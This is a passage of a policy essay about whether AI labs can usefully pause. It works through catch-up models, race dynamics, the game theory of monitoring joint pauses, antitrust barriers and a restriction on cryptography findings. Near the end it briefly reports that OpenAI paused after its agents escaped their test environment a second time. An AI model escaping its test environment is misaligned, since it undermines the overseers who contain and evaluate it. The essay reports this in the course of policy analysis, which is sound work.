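dF_B/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · (F − F_B)

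The left side is the follower's monthly gain in capability. The symbols on the right are:

- *F* is the leader's capability and *F_B* is the follower's.
- *a* is the speed of the follower's own research at the start.
- *γ* is the rate at which its research capacity grows as it installs more chips, and *t* is the time in months.
- *φ(F_B)/φ(0)* is how much better models speed up research. This factor rises tenfold between 0 and 1.
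- *δ* is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. That learning stops if the follower takes the lead.

If the leader halts, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. The follower starts at the speed the leader had at the same level. The leader sped up from there, but the follower slows down, because 81% of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader and there is less left to learn as the gap closes. The last stretch depends mostly on the follower's own research, which is as productive as if it had 1.7% of the leader's computing power.

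In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to repeat the leader's last six months of progress, even if it learns nothing from the leader. It is faster because its research capacity is already 41% greater than the leader's was six months ago, and is still growing. If it could also learn from the leader, it would catch up sooner.

The next table applies Gan's formula to some other rivals. The first, third and fourth rows are Gan's own figures.

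| Leader's head start | Follower's computing power, relative to the leader's | Learning from the leader | Months until it catches a halted leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Equivalent to 1.7% | 10.6% of the gap a month | 12.0 |
| 6 months | 10% | None | 11.3 |
| 6 months | 50% | None | 6.0 |
| 6 months | 100% | None | 4.4 |
| 3 months | 100% | None | 2.6 |
| 1 month | 100% | None | 0.9 |

None of these figures is a forecast. The 12 months in the first row is an assumption of the scenario, as is the six-month lag, and Gan chose *a* and *δ* to reproduce the 12 months. The other rows assume that computing power doubles every six months and that a country needs four times as much computing power to double its pace of research. Gan also did not estimate how fast companies learn from one another, and staff move between American companies more easily than between the United States and China.

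OpenAI and Anthropic can both buy advanced chips, so the lower rows of the table probably describe them better than the first. A company one month ahead of an equally equipped rival could pause for less than a month before losing its lead. If all the American companies paused together, their nearest rivals would be Chinese developers with far less computing power. The upper rows fit that case better. A joint pause could therefore last much longer than a lone one, at least until the Chinese developers caught up by buying chips or by learning from the leaders' published work and their models' answers.

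### What the leader does with the time

How much a pause reduces risk depends on what the leader does during it. In Gan's scenario, two countries racing at full speed have an 80% chance of a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research effort into safety, the chance falls to 29%. If it instead uses all its computing power to serve customers during the pause, the chance is still 71%.

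Those figures assume, generously, that the danger ends for everyone once the first country reaches the top of the scale. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it gets there too, the 12-month safety pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. The benefit of pausing unilaterally therefore depends almost entirely on whether the first country to reach the top can make the follower's AI safe as well. The starting level of danger also comes from the scenario, not from measurement.

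Slowing down can make matters worse. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule lowers the risk from the leader's own models but raises the total risk from 80% to 97%, because the slowdown comes late, when models are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up. Anthropic's promise to use its lead would also take effect late, once AI can automate research. The promise would work more like Gan's 12-month pause if the company acted on it at once and put the time into safety, but more like the ceiling if the company kept advancing its models and slowed only when one looked dangerous.

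In his September essay, Amodei writes that he thought calls to pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could learn little about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. He believes they can learn more from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By Gan's reasoning, a company with an equally equipped rival could not provide that much time on its own, because even a rival six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months.

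### Why a narrow lead makes a developer less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a reason why a leader might not pause. In its model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.

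Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Its payoff is then about *s* − *Δ*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. The second team therefore does better by undercutting whenever *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so *Δ*/*e* is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

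An enmity of 1 means that the leader considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With that enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. A wider lead also raises the safety level and reduces the risk.

More competitors usually mean a narrower lead. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, the leader's average margin over the second-best team falls from 1/3 with two teams to 1/6 with five. With an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the average risk of disaster from 67% to 83%. The danger is greatest when cutting corners matters more than skill.

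Another result is that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. A team that knows it is slightly behind can tell that a small cut in safety will win the race, which it could only guess if it didn't know where it stood. Public rankings could therefore increase the pressure to cut safety, but nobody could enforce an agreement to slow down without some way of seeing what the others were doing.

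The model's harshest assumption is a single race with one winner. In reality, the leading AI system changes every few weeks, and companies that lose the lead go on selling theirs. Customers may also avoid a supplier that has had a serious accident. The pressure to cut corners on any single release is therefore probably much weaker than in the model. It would be closer to the level in the model if, as Amodei fears, AI began improving itself so quickly that a small lead became permanent.

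### Why rivals might stop together

Joint restraint changes the payoffs because neither side falls behind. Gan illustrates this with invented numbers for two countries. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0.6 and the other gets 3.2. Without any checks, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0.

Monitoring can make a joint pause hold. A country that secretly advances gets a payoff of 3.2 if nobody finds out in time, but 1.0 if the other side discovers it and restarts. At those values, a country no longer gains by cheating once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, so monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat even if it misses about two thirds of attempts.

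Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a follower that breaks the agreement later can catch up faster, which leaves less time to discover the violation. That time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months, or after nearly 32 months if the cost of monitoring is halved. Between two countries with equal computing power and a six-month gap, the agreement could not start at the original monitoring cost but could at half that cost.

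In the first step of Amodei's plan, each leading company would give outside evaluators, acting as inspectors, the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check the company's promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for anyone else. The second step requires agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The third requires agreement from other governments, including authoritarian ones.

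Anthropic thus acted alone on the step that slows it down only a little, and left any larger slowdown to the steps that need others to take part. This fits its reasons for dropping the 2023 promise, but a company that mainly wanted to look careful would do the same, so the plan doesn't show how much Anthropic would sacrifice.

### The antitrust problem

Competitors that agree to slow down may break the law. US courts treat an agreement between rivals to limit output as a serious offence, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

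In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but thought the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, also responded favourably on the day the essay appeared.

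Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of all such subscribers. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely through the exchange of 12 September, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. Huamani notes that the plaintiffs also cite the July petition, in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to the companies asking Congress for an exemption.

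The plaintiffs will need to prove an agreement, and four executives praising the same idea in public is weak evidence of one. Altman's reply in particular was closer to a call for regulation than a promise to slow down. Even if the case fails, lawyers at each company now have a reason to stop their executives from answering the next proposal.

The subscribers' complaint also has some merit. A joint slowdown would take away part of a customer's bargaining power, since no rival would be racing to offer something better. Amodei wrote that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which worries a customer because the leader stays ahead if every company slows equally.

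In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects on similar grounds. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it down. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Because he objects to who sets the pace, a law that bound Anthropic along with everyone else would answer much of his objection, but a waiver alone would not, since the companies would still decide among themselves.

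Neither an exemption nor regulation seemed likely in September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. But on 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's subjects. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

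The accord made it politically safer for the companies to share safety practices but did not commit them to slow down. Only Congress can change the antitrust laws, so a signing ceremony would not shield an agreement on how fast to develop AI from those laws. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, which would remove most of the antitrust problem for whatever the rules covered.

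### Restricting findings about cryptography

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on something narrower. Their AI models had discovered weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and the companies had told the US government. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

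The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, did not announce a pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

This kind of joint restraint is much easier than a slowdown. Customers lose almost nothing, since hardly any want to break encryption, and neither company falls behind in the markets it cares about. The government wanted even more restraint than the companies offered. It would be hard to build an antitrust case on these facts, so the statement is little evidence of whether the same two companies could agree to train weaker models.

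The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing research that uses AI to find weaknesses in cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argued for careful disclosure but warned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a follower's model can find the same weaknesses months later, a pause by the leaders would mainly delay the people trying to replace the broken methods.

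Her argument is a stronger objection to the agency's reported request than to the companies' statement, because the companies restricted their findings but kept working. It does imply a limit on what secrecy can achieve, since replacing an encryption method throughout the world's computers usually takes years, far longer than any measured lag between leading models and their followers. The restriction is therefore most useful if the people who maintain important systems learn enough, early enough, to start replacing weak encryption.

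### What a lone promise can still do

The case against promises made by one company alone is strongest when the company promises to stop completely and has an equal rival. Stopping would not delay the frontier, the company could lose its influence, and other companies could not rely on the promise, as Anthropic's change of mind showed. Yet OpenAI, despite having close rivals, paused training in the summer of 2026 and, according to a late-September headline in Fortune, paused again after its agents escaped their test environment a second time. Both pauses followed OpenAI's own accidents, when carrying on might have harmed it more than a short delay. They are therefore better evidence that companies can pause briefly for repairs than that they would stop for months.

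A company that makes a conditional promise loses little ground to its rivals, since it stops only if they do. But if every company made only promises of this kind, none would have to move first. Anthropic will match its rivals' safeguards if all of them have strong ones, and Google DeepMind suggested that its own measures might depend on other developers'. OpenAI's clause has a different flaw. If each company is only slightly more careful than a more careless rival, the most careless company still roughly determines how careful the rest are.

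Conditional promises are more useful when outsiders can check them. A company that can see its rivals' safeguards has less excuse to assume the worst about them, and a company that fails to match those safeguards is easier to shame. Outside evaluators embedded in the companies could help a future agreement more than another promise to pause would, but only if several companies admit them and they are free to publish what they find.

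Some evidence suggests that rivals copy practices that are easy to adopt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when Anthropic hires someone who chose it for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterward. This is an anecdote from someone with a stake in the matter, but the mechanism is plausible in an industry where a few thousand people can choose their employer. Amodei adds that it works best for a company in the lead, which is a self-serving argument for Anthropic to keep racing.

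The spread of embedded evaluators is easier to check. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September. Amodei says the White House accord, which came 17 days later, advocated similar steps across the industry. Officials may have had the idea already, and the accord is voluntary. Still, Anthropic had shown that at least one leading company would accept the arrangement, which made it harder for others to call it impossible.

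Governments have based laws partly on company safety frameworks before, according to GovAI. Those laws mostly adopted the duty to assess risks and publish plans, which is also the part of its policy that Anthropic kept in its February revision. In November Amodei proposed that Congress go further, with embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules on the pace of frontier development. He said Anthropic had voluntarily taken some first steps towards following these principles.

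He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", three years after his company promised to do so if necessary. He made one exception, saying Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise does not depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic alone would decide whether the condition had been met, and outsiders have no test for it.
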